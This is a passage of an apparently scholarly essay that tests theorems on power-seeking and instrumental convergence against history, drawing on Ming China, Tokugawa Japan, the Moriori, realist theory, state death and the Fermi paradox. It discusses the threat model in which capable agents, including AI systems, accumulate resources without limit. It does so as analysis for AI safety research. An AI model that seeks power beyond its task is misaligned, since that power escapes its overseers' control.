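The main exception to this uncertainty is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It includes every lottery that any other position offers, so there is no need to compare different kinds of power. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If ruin is worth 0 and the best outcome 1, an agent that expects 0.3 from its present life should accept up to a 70 per cent chance of ruin to gain absolute power, but one that expects 0.98 should accept only 2 per cent. Tarsney likewise thinks absolute power would tempt most agents unless they already expected something very good or gaining it required a very large sacrifice.

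He doesn't work out what happens if an agent dislikes power for its own sake. He suggests that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to dislike power in this way than to like it, so on balance it might still lean towards power. That assumption doesn't hold for the early friars and the Amish, because we do know something about them.

No ruler in the four societies could come close to absolute power. Even Yongle's dynasty could not hold Vietnam, and the shoguns always had rival lords to watch. Every ruler had to choose between different kinds of power, or between power and something else he valued. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and can rule out good things such as a quiet private life.

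Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use states as an example of limited ambition. They point out that a state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, because it may care somewhat about the welfare of people in other countries. It may also spare its neighbours because conquering them would do it more harm than good. The example shows that seeking power can have limits, but not whether those limits come from a state's goals or from the drawbacks of conquest.

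The theory is more informative about choices where one option offers everything another does and a little more, with almost no drawback. Learning something without effort is close to such a case, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. As one would expect, the shoguns kept collecting foreign news after they forbade their subjects to travel abroad.

The Carthusians, who gave away presents and filled in the iron mines on their pasture, are harder for the theory to explain. A defender of the theory can reply that the monks had a specific reason to refuse these resources, since possessions and miners would disturb their solitude. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow for that kind of reason.

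The reply is reasonable, but it could explain any refusal. Gallow proves that if an agent can care about its own choices as well as their results, every available action is the best one under infinitely many sets of desires. A historian can always attribute one of these sets to a group that turned something down. So no single case of restraint can refute the claim that more resources would help with *most* goals.

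This protection also means that defenders can't use expansion as proof. The theory fits the Ming conquests in the southwest, but it would fit equally well if the Ming court had made no conquests there. Counting the societies that expanded wouldn't help either, because the theorems are about goals picked at random, and human goals aren't random. Most people want food and status, and both take resources.

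A narrower claim about people can still be tested. If resources become much easier to get and little else changes, a group with a satiable goal should gather somewhat more and then stop again. In the first table, when the cost falls from 1 to 0.01, the agent with a ceiling goes from gathering 23 units to 69, while the agent without one goes from 9 to 999. A difference that large should be visible even in poor records. The Carthusian house on the edge of London, which kept its numbers low although gifts were easy to come by, behaved more like the agent with a ceiling.

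No such test can show whether a singleton would expand without limit, because two groups that behaved alike when expansion took as many resources as it did in medieval times might behave very differently if reaching the next star system took almost none.

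## How often do societies stop, and what can a few chosen cases prove?

Ming China, Tokugawa Japan, the Amish and the monastic orders all stopped expanding, but a search for such cases can't show how common stopping is, because it leaves out the societies that kept expanding. The pursuit claim is about *most* capable agents, so testing it requires knowing what share of societies stopped.

Suppose one theory predicts that 5 per cent of societies will stop expanding and another predicts 30 per cent. A historian searches 100 societies for examples and finds at least four. The chance that the 100 would include at least four is about 74 per cent under the first theory and almost 100 per cent under the second. Finding at least four therefore favours the second theory by only 1/0.74, or about 1.35 to 1.

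Another historian draws 20 societies at random and finds that six of them stopped. That result favours the 30 per cent theory by

(0.30/0.05)<sup>6</sup> × (0.70/0.95)<sup>14</sup>,

or about 650 to 1. If only one of the 20 had stopped, the sample would have favoured the 5 per cent theory by about 55 to 1.

Even a random sample is useful only if the historian judges correctly which societies stopped. Suppose he mistakes one in ten expanding societies for one that stopped. The theories then predict that 14.5 and 37 per cent of societies will *appear* to have stopped, and six in 20 favours the 30 per cent theory by only about 4 to 1. The mistake is easy to make. A historian who looked only at the treasure fleets would conclude that the Ming had stopped expanding just when they were sending their largest armies into the southwest.

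Only a claim that *every* capable agent seeks more resources would fall to a single true exception, however the historian came across it.

### Five thousand years of growth curves

In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, the political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997) treated each coloured patch in a historical atlas as a state and measured its area at successive dates. He defined a state's duration as the time it spent above half its stable maximum size, and its rise time as the time it took to grow from 20 to 80 per cent of that size. Among 78 major states that had run their full course, the median duration was 130 years, with no trend over five millennia. Only 16 lasted 300 years or more. States that grew slowly tended to last somewhat longer. His rough formula puts duration at 25 times the square root of rise time, with both in years. A state that rose in 25 years would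 therefore last about 125 years, and one that rose in 100 would last about 250.

Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Empires*, list 98 major empires and note that the early part of the curve often resembles the growth of bacteria that have plenty of food but limited space. The usual equation for such growth is

d*A*/d*t* = *rA*(1 − *A*/*M*),

where *A* is the area, *M* is the maximum and *r* is the growth rate at the start. While *A* is small, the state grows by the same percentage each year, and as *A* approaches *M*, growth falls towards zero. Going from 20 to 80 per cent of the maximum takes about 2.8/*r* years. The Manchu empire took 140 years, which implies early growth of about 2 per cent a year. Another chapter of the same book, *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, warns that real curves sometimes depart widely from this model.

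Taken at face value, the curves give a stopping rate of 100 per cent, since no empire grew forever, but they don't show why each one stopped. Bacteria stop multiplying when they run out of room. For an empire, *M* could equally stand for a limit set by a ruler's ambition, a mountain range, a rival's army or the distance a messenger can ride.

Better evidence comes from periods when it became easier to rule at a distance. Taagepera (1978), in *Size and Duration of Empires*, found that the largest empires grew from about 1.3 million square kilometres to 5 million between roughly 700 and 500 BC. He credits new ways of delegating power to provincial governors without letting them become independent, and the Persians also sped up messages with relay stations. There may have been another jump after 1600, which he links to the compass and later the telegraph. If earlier kings had stopped because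 they had enough land, easier control should have made much less difference, so the growth suggests that at least some rulers had wanted more all along. However, this evidence covers only the most successful conqueror of each age, and the typical king may have had more modest aims.

Taagepera's table for the Ming gives 3.9 million square kilometres in 1400, 6.5 million in 1450 and 3.9 million in 1513. By this measure, Ming China was larger 17 years after the last treasure fleet came home than before the first one sailed. The voyages themselves don't show up in these figures because they added almost no land. The figures are also coarse. The table lists northern Vietnam as Ming territory by 1400, six years before Yongle invaded it, and the total for 1450 includes gains in Mongolia, which the court can hardly have held firmly a year after the Mongols captured its emperor.

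Area is also a poor guide to resources. Around 800, the Islamic Caliphate covered more than twice as much land as Tang China but had about 34 million people, compared with China's 50 million.

The most serious difficulty is that Taagepera's list has the opposite bias to a list of societies that stopped, because a state has to expand a good deal before anyone includes it. Book and Sword's blog post *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) says that even some large states are missing and objects that the data rest on research from the 1970s and earlier. When Peter Turchin and his colleagues checked newer atlases, they added eight empires, including the Gupta and Kushan empires of India. Since the list leaves out small societies, the curves can show how long large states kept their size, but not what share of all societies tried to become large.

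### Declining powers that cut back

In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) chose cases in a better way. They looked for every occasion since 1870 when a great power fell in the ranking by share of world economic output and the change lasted at least five years. They found 18, and only then examined how each country responded. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their International Security summary for policymakers, reports that the declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of the cases, or 61 to 83 per cent. By retrenchment they mean steps such as relying more on allies, spending less on the armed forces and staying out of disputes. Countries that were falling faster retrenched more.

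The cuts were mild. Over five years, the average declining power reduced its military personnel by 0.8 per cent, while others increased theirs by 2.1 per cent. Its military spending still rose by 2.2 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the others. It was also 26 per cent less likely to start a dispute with another state.

MacDonald and Parent recommend retrenchment because they think it works. Six of the 15 countries that may have retrenched regained their former rank, and none of the three others did. This is weak evidence that retrenching helped, because if each of the three had the same 40 per cent chance of recovering, all three would still fail about 22 per cent of the time (0.6<sup>3</sup>).

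In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), a review of their later book, the historian Philip Zelikow agrees with their general argument but not with how they measure decline. He points out that none of the book's 16 cases is American or Chinese. A measure based on economic rank misses the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, when tens of millions of Chinese people starved. China became more aggressive in those years, breaking with the Soviet Union and attacking India. Zelikow still expects that a larger set of cases, based on when countries believed they were declining, would also include many examples of retrenchment.

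His account of Russia shows why a high rate of retrenchment does little to weaken the pursuit claim. After military defeat and revolution in 1904 and 1905, Russia gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled an old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy. In 1912 it began a large arms programme, and its ministers soon became more assertive in the Balkans. Russia in 1907 was recovering its strength, as an agent that wanted power over the long run would, though an observer at the time might have thought it had stopped expanding.

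### A rising power that held back

A country that is growing richer and still doesn't expand is a harder case for the pursuit claim. By 1885 the United States was the richest country in the world but, by military and diplomatic measures, a minor power. The political scientist Zakaria tried to explain this gap in *From Wealth to Power* (1998) by examining 54 occasions between 1865 and 1908 when the country could have extended its influence abroad. According to a 1999 review of the book from FEE, a free-market think tank, American governments took 6 of 22 opportunities (27 per cent) between 1865 and 1889, including the purchase of Alaska, and 25 of 32 (78 per cent) between 1889 and 1908, including Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the Philippines.

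Zakaria explains the pause by arguing that a rich nation can have a weak government. Its leaders can use "only that fraction of national power that the state apparatus can extract" (quoted in Mises Review). After the Civil War, Congress fought the president for control of foreign policy, and the federal government had few officials and a small army. William Seward, the secretary of state who bought Alaska, wanted much more territory but couldn't get the Senate to approve it. By the 1890s the presidency was stronger and the civil service more professional, and expansion resumed. If he is right, the country paused mainly because its institutions were deadlocked, much like the Ming court, and not because its leaders had lost interest in expanding.

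Critics found weaknesses in this account. FEE's reviewer pointed out that the United States expanded enthusiastically under President James Polk in the 1840s, when its government was far weaker. By Taagepera's figures, the country grew from 4.6 million square kilometres in 1820 to 7.8 million in 1848. In a review also titled *From Wealth to Power*, Sabet finds the argument close to circular. Zakaria says a stronger state caused expansion, but he also says a growing economy created the stronger state, so national wealth may explain both. Sabet adds that Zakaria himself blames an economic depression for the fading of interest in Cuba.

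The United States was also gathering land at home. During the same decades, its army forced Native American peoples of the plains onto reservations, and settlers, ranchers and railway companies took over their land. Atlases don't show this expansion because the United States had already claimed the territory.

Zakaria's method has the great advantage of counting the opportunities to expand that Americans turned down as well as those they took. But it would tend to miss a contented state, because he could list an opportunity only if somebody had considered it, and a government that had all it wanted would seldom consider annexing anything.

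### Where the costs of size meet the gains

Economists can explain why countries stop expanding without assuming that anyone in them is satisfied with what they have. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) proposes that a larger country can share the expense of courts, roads and an army among more taxpayers. In this theory, however, a larger population also disagrees more about what the government should do, and everyone has to live under the same laws and foreign policy.

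A simplified example shows how these forces fix a size. Suppose a government costs 100 units a year to run, however many people it serves. In a country of *s* million people, each million pays 100/*s*. Suppose also that living under policies designed for everyone is as bad, for each million, as losing another *s*/4. The total burden is

100/*s* + *s*/4,

which is smallest at 20 million people, when each part is 5 and the sum is 10. At either 10 million or 40 million, the total is 12.5. A country of 20 million would therefore make its people worse off by annexing a neighbour, even if the neighbour put up no resistance. If the government cost only 25 units to run, the best size would fall to 10 million.

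Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, add that a large country is safer from attack and gives its firms a larger market. They observe that if size had only benefits, the world should be a single state. They doubt that administrative difficulties prevent this, because these become serious only in very large countries, and the median country had about 6 million people. They put more weight on people's differing preferences.

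Free trade makes a large territory less valuable because a firm in a small country can sell to the whole world. The number of independent countries rose from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002, as empires broke up and trade became freer. Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 people, had the world's highest income per head in 2000. A country can therefore gather resources without gaining land. If a state gave up a poor colony and doubled its trade, Taagepera's graphs would show only that it had shrunk.

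In this theory, a country stops expanding when the drawbacks of further growth match the benefits, even though everyone would still like to be richer. The stopping point depends on whose benefits count. Alesina and colleagues remark that rulers, especially undemocratic ones, have always treated size as a measure of power and tried to enlarge their territory. A king who kept the taxes and ignored his subjects' complaints would keep annexing neighbours well after his country's population passed 20 million. The theory therefore predicts that countries will break up as they become more democratic.

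### As much power as possible, or enough to be safe?

In international relations, the debate between two kinds of "realist" comes closest to the question of whether capable agents ever have enough. Both kinds think states must protect themselves because no authority stands above them, but they disagree about how much power this requires.

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* appeared in 1979, thought that states care first about keeping their position. He believed power helps a state survive only up to a point, because one that grows too strong frightens the others into combining against it. His evidence came largely from how alliances form. In 1894, for example, republican France allied itself with tsarist Russia. The two governments had little in common except a border with Germany, which was becoming the strongest state in Europe. Defensive realists, who follow Waltz,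 also point to the coalitions that defeated Napoleon and Hitler.

John Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, replied in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state can never be sure what its neighbours intend or how much power it will need in twenty years. He argued that the safest course is to become so strong that nobody can threaten it, so great powers take whatever share of the world's power they can get at an acceptable risk. He supported this with histories of Japan from 1868, Germany from 1862, Italy from 1861 and the Soviet Union, each of which tried to expand when it saw a good chance. To the objection that aggression doesn't benefit the aggressor, he replied that the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, or about 62 per cent.

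That count has the same selection problem as a list of societies that stopped. Leaders mostly start wars they expect to win, and the 63 leave out the attacks they decided against. Even with a 62 per cent chance of victory, conquest is a bad bet if defeat would take away twice as much as victory would bring. Waltz's evidence has a weakness too, since coalitions like the one against Napoleon form in response to states that seek domination. It shows that seeking domination can be unwise, but also that some states seek it anyway.

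Waltz and Mearsheimer's disagreement closely fits the claims about instrumental convergence, though neither man was writing about AI. Both treat survival as the state's main goal and power as a means to it. Waltz denies that more power always helps, for much the same reason that Bostrom made an exception for agents with rivals of similar strength. Mearsheimer comes closest to the pursuit claim, but even he allows a stopping point. He thinks a great power can realistically dominate only its own region, because it is so hard to land an army on a defended coast. He uses this to explain why Britain and the United States did not try to conquer continental Europe.

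Zakaria tried to test the two views on the United States. Beisner, in *Strong State, Weaker Theory*, sums up the rival predictions as states expanding "when they can" or "when they must". Zakaria found that Americans tended to pull back when foreign powers threatened them and to expand when nobody did, the opposite of what defensive realism, the "when they must" view, predicts. According to Sabet, Zakaria judged that his own version of the "when they can" theory best explained 15 of the 22 early cases and defensive realism only two, with five unclear.

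The score is less decisive than it looks, because Zakaria chose the cases, judged the threats and did the scoring. Beisner disputes some of his readings, such as that Seward was retreating when he waited before forcing French troops out of Mexico. He also asks why power and threats can't both matter, and thinks Zakaria neglects ideas. Presidents Carter and Reagan had much the same state to work with but very different views on how to use it. Lynn-Jones, in *Realism and America's Rise*, found the case against defensive realism "more stimulating than convincing", though he was persuaded that American leaders sought a larger role when they saw their power grow.

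Tokugawa Japan doesn't settle the matter either. It faced no serious foreign threat for most of two centuries, so Waltz would expect it not to expand. Mearsheimer could answer that any large conquest would have required crossing the sea, and that Hideyoshi's army had already tried that and failed.

### Is restraint normal?

Some writers think restraint is so widespread that endless acquisition is the exception. Richard Heinberg, an American writer on energy, makes this case in Post Carbon Institute's *Optimum Power*, a chapter of one of his books. He proposes an "optimum power principle", by which living things and societies give up some power now to have more over a longer period.

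His examples include thermostats, saints and several societies. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, a hunter who brings home a fine animal has to call it skinny and worthless. If he doesn't, the others mock it for him, so that he won't come to think of himself as a big man. The Bayaka of the Congo put cones of leaves on paths into parts of the forest where hunting had gone badly, to warn others to stay away while the game recovered. Other peoples have banned hunting in certain seasons or places, or by certain methods. Britons accepted rationing during the Second World War, and consumer spending fell by 15 per cent in the first three years. Costa Rica abolished its armed forces in 1948.

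By Heinberg's own definition, however, most of this restraint is a way of gaining power. Suppose a lake holds 1,000 fish and the stock replaces 200 a year. A village that takes 200 a year will, by the sixth year, have eaten more than one that took them all at once, and it will still have the fish stock. An agent with almost any lasting goal would show the same restraint. This is good evidence against the idea that capable agents take whatever they can as fast as they can, but it fits Omohundro's drive to use resources well. Other examples concern power over other people. Mocking a hunter keeps him from dominating his neighbours but doesn't stop the band from eating the meat.

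Heinberg concedes that elites rarely give up power voluntarily and that farming societies tended to outgrow their land. He also thinks people moving into new territory often hunted their prey to extinction and that their descendants learned to conserve only by trial and error.

Some anthropologists doubt that even the later hunters were conserving anything on purpose. A few people with simple weapons can leave plenty of game without trying. In 1993 Michael Alvard reported that Piro hunters in Peru did not spare the species most vulnerable to overhunting, and chose prey much as people would if they wanted the most meat for their effort. Eric Smith and Mark Wishnie reviewed the wider evidence in 2000 and concluded that deliberate conservation is rare in small societies.

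The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins challenged the pursuit claim more directly. In an essay based on his remarks at a 1966 conference, he called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society". He argued that people can satisfy their wants either by producing a lot or by wanting little, and that foragers had done the second. He relied on Richard Lee's count of work at a !Kung camp in 1964, where adults spent about 15 hours a week getting food, and on a 1948 study in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, where people spent four or five hours a day on it. They could have gathered more but rested, talked and slept instead.

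The evidence that foragers had a goal they could satisfy, and lived by it for a very long time, is weaker than the essay's fame suggests. Lee's figure of 15 hours a week left out cooking, toolmaking and other chores. When he later included them, the total was more than 40 hours. The Arnhem Land study followed small groups for only a couple of weeks. David Kaplan, who reviewed these problems in 2000, added that many foragers went hungry in some seasons and that many of their children died.

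Sahlins also gave a reason other than contentment for owning little. People who move camp every few weeks have to carry whatever they own, so another pot or blanket soon becomes a burden. Foragers who stayed in one place acquired more. On the Pacific coast of Canada, where salmon were plentiful and people could dry and store them, chiefs accumulated food, valuables and slaves. This suggests that many mobile foragers stopped acquiring things because they would have had to carry them, though they may also have been content.

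In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued that people have often chosen how to live and have sometimes returned to earlier ways of living. In the opening chapter, *Farewell to Humanity's Childhood*, they reject the idea that farming and cities forced everyone into hierarchy. They write that many early farming communities had few ranks and that a surprising number of the first cities had no need of authoritarian rulers. They later describe peoples of California who knew about farming from their neighbours but lived on acorns and other wild foods. They also describe how people in Britain largely gave up growing cereals around 3300 BC and went back to gathering hazelnuts, while keeping their cattle and pigs.

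A society can turn down farming without turning down resources. Acorns and fish supported some of the densest populations in North America north of Mexico, so Native Californians may have seen little to gain from planting maize. In Britain, a worse climate may have made cereals less reliable. Societies that refused hierarchy are a better example of people resisting power, but their members were resisting other people's power over them, and people with almost any goal have reason to do that.

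The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued that Graeber and Wengrow's book often goes beyond its sources, particularly when it describes cities without rulers, because archaeologists may not have found or recognized signs of rulers there. The historian Walter Scheidel thought the book gave too little weight to material conditions. He granted that its examples show people could refuse farming or kings for centuries, but pointed out that farming states still spread across most of the world.

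## What became of societies that stopped?

Farming could have spread across most of the world even if most people would rather have hunted and gathered. Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that nobody chose the change. An acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of wild land, so farmers outnumbered the foragers they fought for territory. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease than foragers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen farming if they could have decided together.

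His account is an example of the selection claim, which is that competition removes or absorbs groups that do not expand, whatever their goals. If the claim is right, groups that stop expanding should tend to disappear, and the expanding societies in the record are weak evidence of what most societies wanted.

### The parable of the tribes

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984) asks readers to imagine several tribes living within reach of one another. They can all have peace if they all want it, but suppose one sets out to conquer the rest. It wipes out one neighbour and takes its land. It subdues another and remakes it to serve the conquerors. A third tribe flees to poorer land, and the aggressor moves into its old home. A fourth stays and defends itself, but to succeed it has to copy the aggressor's weapons and organization. In every case, the aggressor's way of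 life spreads. Schmookler concludes that no tribe can choose peace alone, but "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power".

A few expanding societies can fill a world in which most are content with the land they have. If one of 100 equal-sized societies doubles its territory every century, it will hold all the land within seven centuries. The outcome would look the same if 60 of the 100 had wanted to expand, so it is almost no evidence of what the other 99 wanted.

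Schmookler compares this to moths in industrial Britain, which grew darker over the generations because birds could easily see pale ones against the soot. The moths grew darker without darkness becoming their purpose, and he likewise doesn't think power was the main concern of most people in history. But he thinks competition did change what some societies wanted. At first they fought because they needed room to live. Later, competition favoured those who wanted power beyond any need. If he is right, power began as an instrumental goal and became a final one for some rulers.

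The theory is hard to test because Schmookler sets no time limit. He allows that weak societies may survive beside strong ones for centuries, but expects them to lose eventually. Expanding societies also end, however. Taagepera's major states typically spent only 130 years above half their maximum size. Supporting the selection claim would require evidence that societies that stopped expanding fell sooner, or more often, than similar ones that continued.

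Schmookler's argument is also about power rather than expansion, and he defines power as "the capacity to achieve one's will against the will of another". A tribe that copies its neighbour's army but uses it only to guard its own valley would fit his parable and still be a counterexample to the selection claim.

### The Moriori

The Moriori settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, some time between 1000 and 1400. Their chief Nunuku forbade war, and they kept his law for 24 generations, according to *The British* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. The New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* includes a history of what happened next.

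In late 1835 a British ship brought about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, to the Chatham Islands in two voyages. They had heard that the islands were attractive and expected little resistance. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* describes the first voyage as so overcrowded and short of water that most passengers arrived sick. The Moriori fed them and nursed them back to health. The newcomers then began to walk across the islands, their customary way of claiming land.

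About 1,000 Moriori men met to decide whether to fight. The younger men wanted to, since the Moriori outnumbered the Māori newcomers two to one. The elders Torea and Tapata answered that Nunuku's law against killing was sacred, and the council agreed not to kill. After the men had gone home, the newcomers attacked. They killed around 300 people, about a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many of them from European diseases, and by 1862 only 101 Moriori remained. In 1870 a colonial court that gave particular weight to conquests made before 1840 awarded more than 97 per cent of the land to Māori.

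The invasion of the Moriori is very close to Schmookler's parable. The invaders had been through part of it themselves, having left their homeland in Taranaki during the Musket Wars, when tribes that had acquired guns early attacked their neighbours. But the Moriori had given up killing as well as expansion. A people who stayed at home and fought off invaders might have kept their islands, so the case is better evidence about pacifism than about contentment.

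The Moriori could keep Nunuku's law for so long because few outsiders could reach them, and European ships ended that protection. Even then, they kept the law. According to Te Ara, they were later proud that no Moriori had killed a single Māori. They had heard the case for fighting and rejected it. If obeying the law was one of their final goals, they achieved it, but they suffered terribly for it. The Moriori survived, although New Zealand schoolbooks once taught that they had died out. Scoop's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill Passes Third Reading* reports about 1,700 registered members.

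### China and Japan face foreign warships

In 1839 a Qing official, Lin Zexu, confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that foreign merchants, mostly British, had brought to Guangzhou. Britain sent warships, and in 1842 the Qing had to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to British trade and pay 21 million silver dollars.

The Ming officials who ended the treasure voyages are hard to blame for this defeat, because the last fleet had come home 406 years before the war began. The Ming dynasty ruled for another 211 years after that fleet returned, and the Manchus who replaced it came by land. The Qing had kept expanding, roughly doubling the size of Ming China, and they still lost to a much smaller country with better ships and guns. The Opium War is therefore poor evidence that staying within one's borders is dangerous, though it is evidence for the danger of falling behind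 in weapons.

Japan faced a similar threat in July 1853, when US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogunate signed a treaty. In 1868 an alliance led by Satsuma and another southwestern domain, Chōshū, overthrew the Tokugawa. The new government built factories, a conscript army and a modern navy. Schmookler treats this as imitation under threat, and quotes the anthropologist David Kaplan's view that Japan had to industrialize "or be gobbled up like the rest".

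Japan then built an empire. It annexed Ryukyu in 1879, Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910, and occupied Manchuria in 1931. Its leaders had defensive reasons for some of this. In 1890 the prime minister, Yamagata Aritomo, argued that Japan could be safe only if it also protected a zone beyond its borders, which included Korea. But fear of a rival in Korea can't explain why Japan later invaded much of China and Southeast Asia. Competition probably forced Japan to arm, but its leaders had more choice about how to use the weapons.

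The empire also did badly on survival. Japan stayed independent and fought no major foreign war for the 214 years between the expulsion of the Portuguese in 1639 and Perry's arrival. The overseas empire lasted only 50 years, from the annexation of Taiwan to 1945, when the Allies took it away and occupied Japan itself. The sea protected Japan much better in 1700 than in 1940, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, a selection process that reliably favoured expanders should not have produced this result. Since the war, Japan has grown far richer on its home islands, under American protection.

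### Which states died after 1816

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who has studied the survival of states since 1816, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to a review quoted by Princeton University Press, which published her book *State Death* (2007). Knowt's student notes on an earlier article of hers, *State Death in the International System*, give 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, or about 25 per cent, most of them violent. That share is lower partly because it includes the many states founded since 1945, few of which have died. The total is only a rough guide because the notes are second-hand.

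Tanisha Fazal found only a loose connection between a state's power and its survival, though the connection should be strong if competition simply removed the weak. Location mattered more than power. In the E-International Relations interview *Tanisha Fazal*, the interviewer summarizes her argument that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are the most likely to be conquered. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland, which Germany and the Soviet Union divided in 1939, was in this position.

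The death of buffer states fits the process Schmookler describes, since both rivals may feel forced to invade a country that neither particularly wants. But it doesn't support the selection claim. A buffer state dies because of where it is, and it might be in just as much danger if it had tried to expand.

Almost no states have been destroyed by force since 1945, even though many of the countries founded since then were small and weak. Costa Rica has survived without an army since 1948. Most small states in this period have been able to forgo expansion with little risk of conquest, which is the opposite of what the selection claim predicts.

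Fazal attributes the change to an international norm against conquest, which the United States has upheld. She warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences shift. In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), she describes the norm as crumbling and cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as the worst recent violation. The norm was never fully observed, however. *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) highlights the smaller seizures of territory that continued after governments had mostly stopped conquering whole countries.

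The norm may not be the only reason states have died less often since 1945. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes a book in which the political scientist Lemke also counts groups that hold territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland. Their death rate seems to have fallen by more than that of recognized states over the same period. This is surprising if the norm works by protecting legal sovereignty, which these groups lack. Nuclear weapons and freer trade may also have made conquest less attractive.

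Conquest is sometimes reversible, too. Many states that "died", including Fiji, Korea and Cambodia, later came back, usually when colonial rule ended, according to an Asian Review of Books review of *Before Colonization*, a book on non-Western states.

### Three ways to ignore competition

In what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He identifies three conditions that could prevent it. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people dislike. Separate states could coordinate well enough to agree on such a ban and enforce it. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its rivals.

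These conditions help explain why some groups that held back survived. The norm against conquest is a form of coordination, though it has depended heavily on one powerful country. The sea gave Tokugawa Japan a defensive advantage until steamships arrived. The Amish live under a government that stops their neighbours from taking their farms. The monasteries also lived under governments, but Henry VIII and Emperor Wuzong seized monastic land, so this kind of protection lasts only as long as rulers choose to provide it.

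Assadi's example of strong defence is the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farming peoples took over most of the good land on the major continents, but for a long time they could not easily reach remote islands, so the most isolated Andamanese could keep their way of life without defeating anyone. Some still live by hunting and gathering, but distance no longer protects them. The people of North Sentinel Island now rely on the Indian government's ban on outside visitors and so, like the Amish, depend on a state that could change its policy.

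Coordination often fails because promises are hard to enforce. Assadi describes two countries that agree the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 per cent of what they would fight over. But the extra resources would make it stronger, and nothing would prevent it from demanding more. He discusses one remedy, in which both sides deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement.

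He also offers a way to estimate the risk. If competition is bound to decide the future whenever all three conditions fail, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Someone who gives each condition an even chance must accept a risk of at least 12.5 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, she would have to be about 79 per cent confident in each.

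### One emperor or many kings

A united country can abandon something useful because no rival is nearby to exploit the mistake. Schmookler applies this idea to China and Europe. Gunpowder came from China, but its rulers worried about bandits and rebels and tried to limit who could make firearms. No European king could do the same, because his neighbours would have gone on making guns. China's rulers could safely slow the spread of guns for centuries, until Europeans arrived with better ones.

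Jared Diamond, an American geographer, made a similar argument about exploration in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). A change of power at a single court ended the treasure voyages for all of China. Many European rulers also declined to explore, but none could make that decision for the whole continent. Columbus took his plan to Spain after failing to persuade the king of Portugal, and once Spain began to profit from the Americas, other kingdoms had reason to send ships of their own.

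Unity allows one decision, whether to expand or to stop, to apply to everybody. It doesn't make a government want to stop. The same united China had sent out larger fleets than any European king could afford.

Division doesn't guarantee an arms race either, as Schmookler acknowledges. India was divided among many kingdoms for most of the period between its ancient empires and British rule, and they fought often but didn't develop new weapons as fast as Europe did. He suggests the stakes were lower. Indian kings often fought for glory, and a king who lost could pay homage to the winner and keep his throne. If that is right, what survives depends on how winners treat losers as well as on competition, and customs can change that treatment without a world government.

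### One expander is enough to fill a galaxy

People who study the possibility of life beyond Earth have a similar debate about the Fermi paradox. The galaxy is about ten billion years old and contains more than a hundred billion stars. If even one civilization had spread from star to star, it should have reached us by now, but we see no sign of one.

Spreading through the galaxy need not take long relative to its age. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy would be about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space would receive in roughly nine hours. Probes at that speed could cross the galaxy in ten million years, a thousandth of its age.

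One possible answer to the Fermi paradox is that advanced civilizations prefer to stay at home. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart replied that this might explain why the inhabitants of one planet did not visit us in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants never changed their minds or why nobody else came. To explain the paradox, a reason to stay at home has to hold for every civilization throughout its history. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, named the mistake of overlooking this the "monocultural fallacy".

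The strength of the reply depends on how many civilizations there have been. Suppose each has a 99 per cent chance of never expanding, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them expanded is about 90 per cent if there have been ten, and about 1 in 23,000 if there have been 1,000. Hart concluded that there are no other civilizations in our galaxy.

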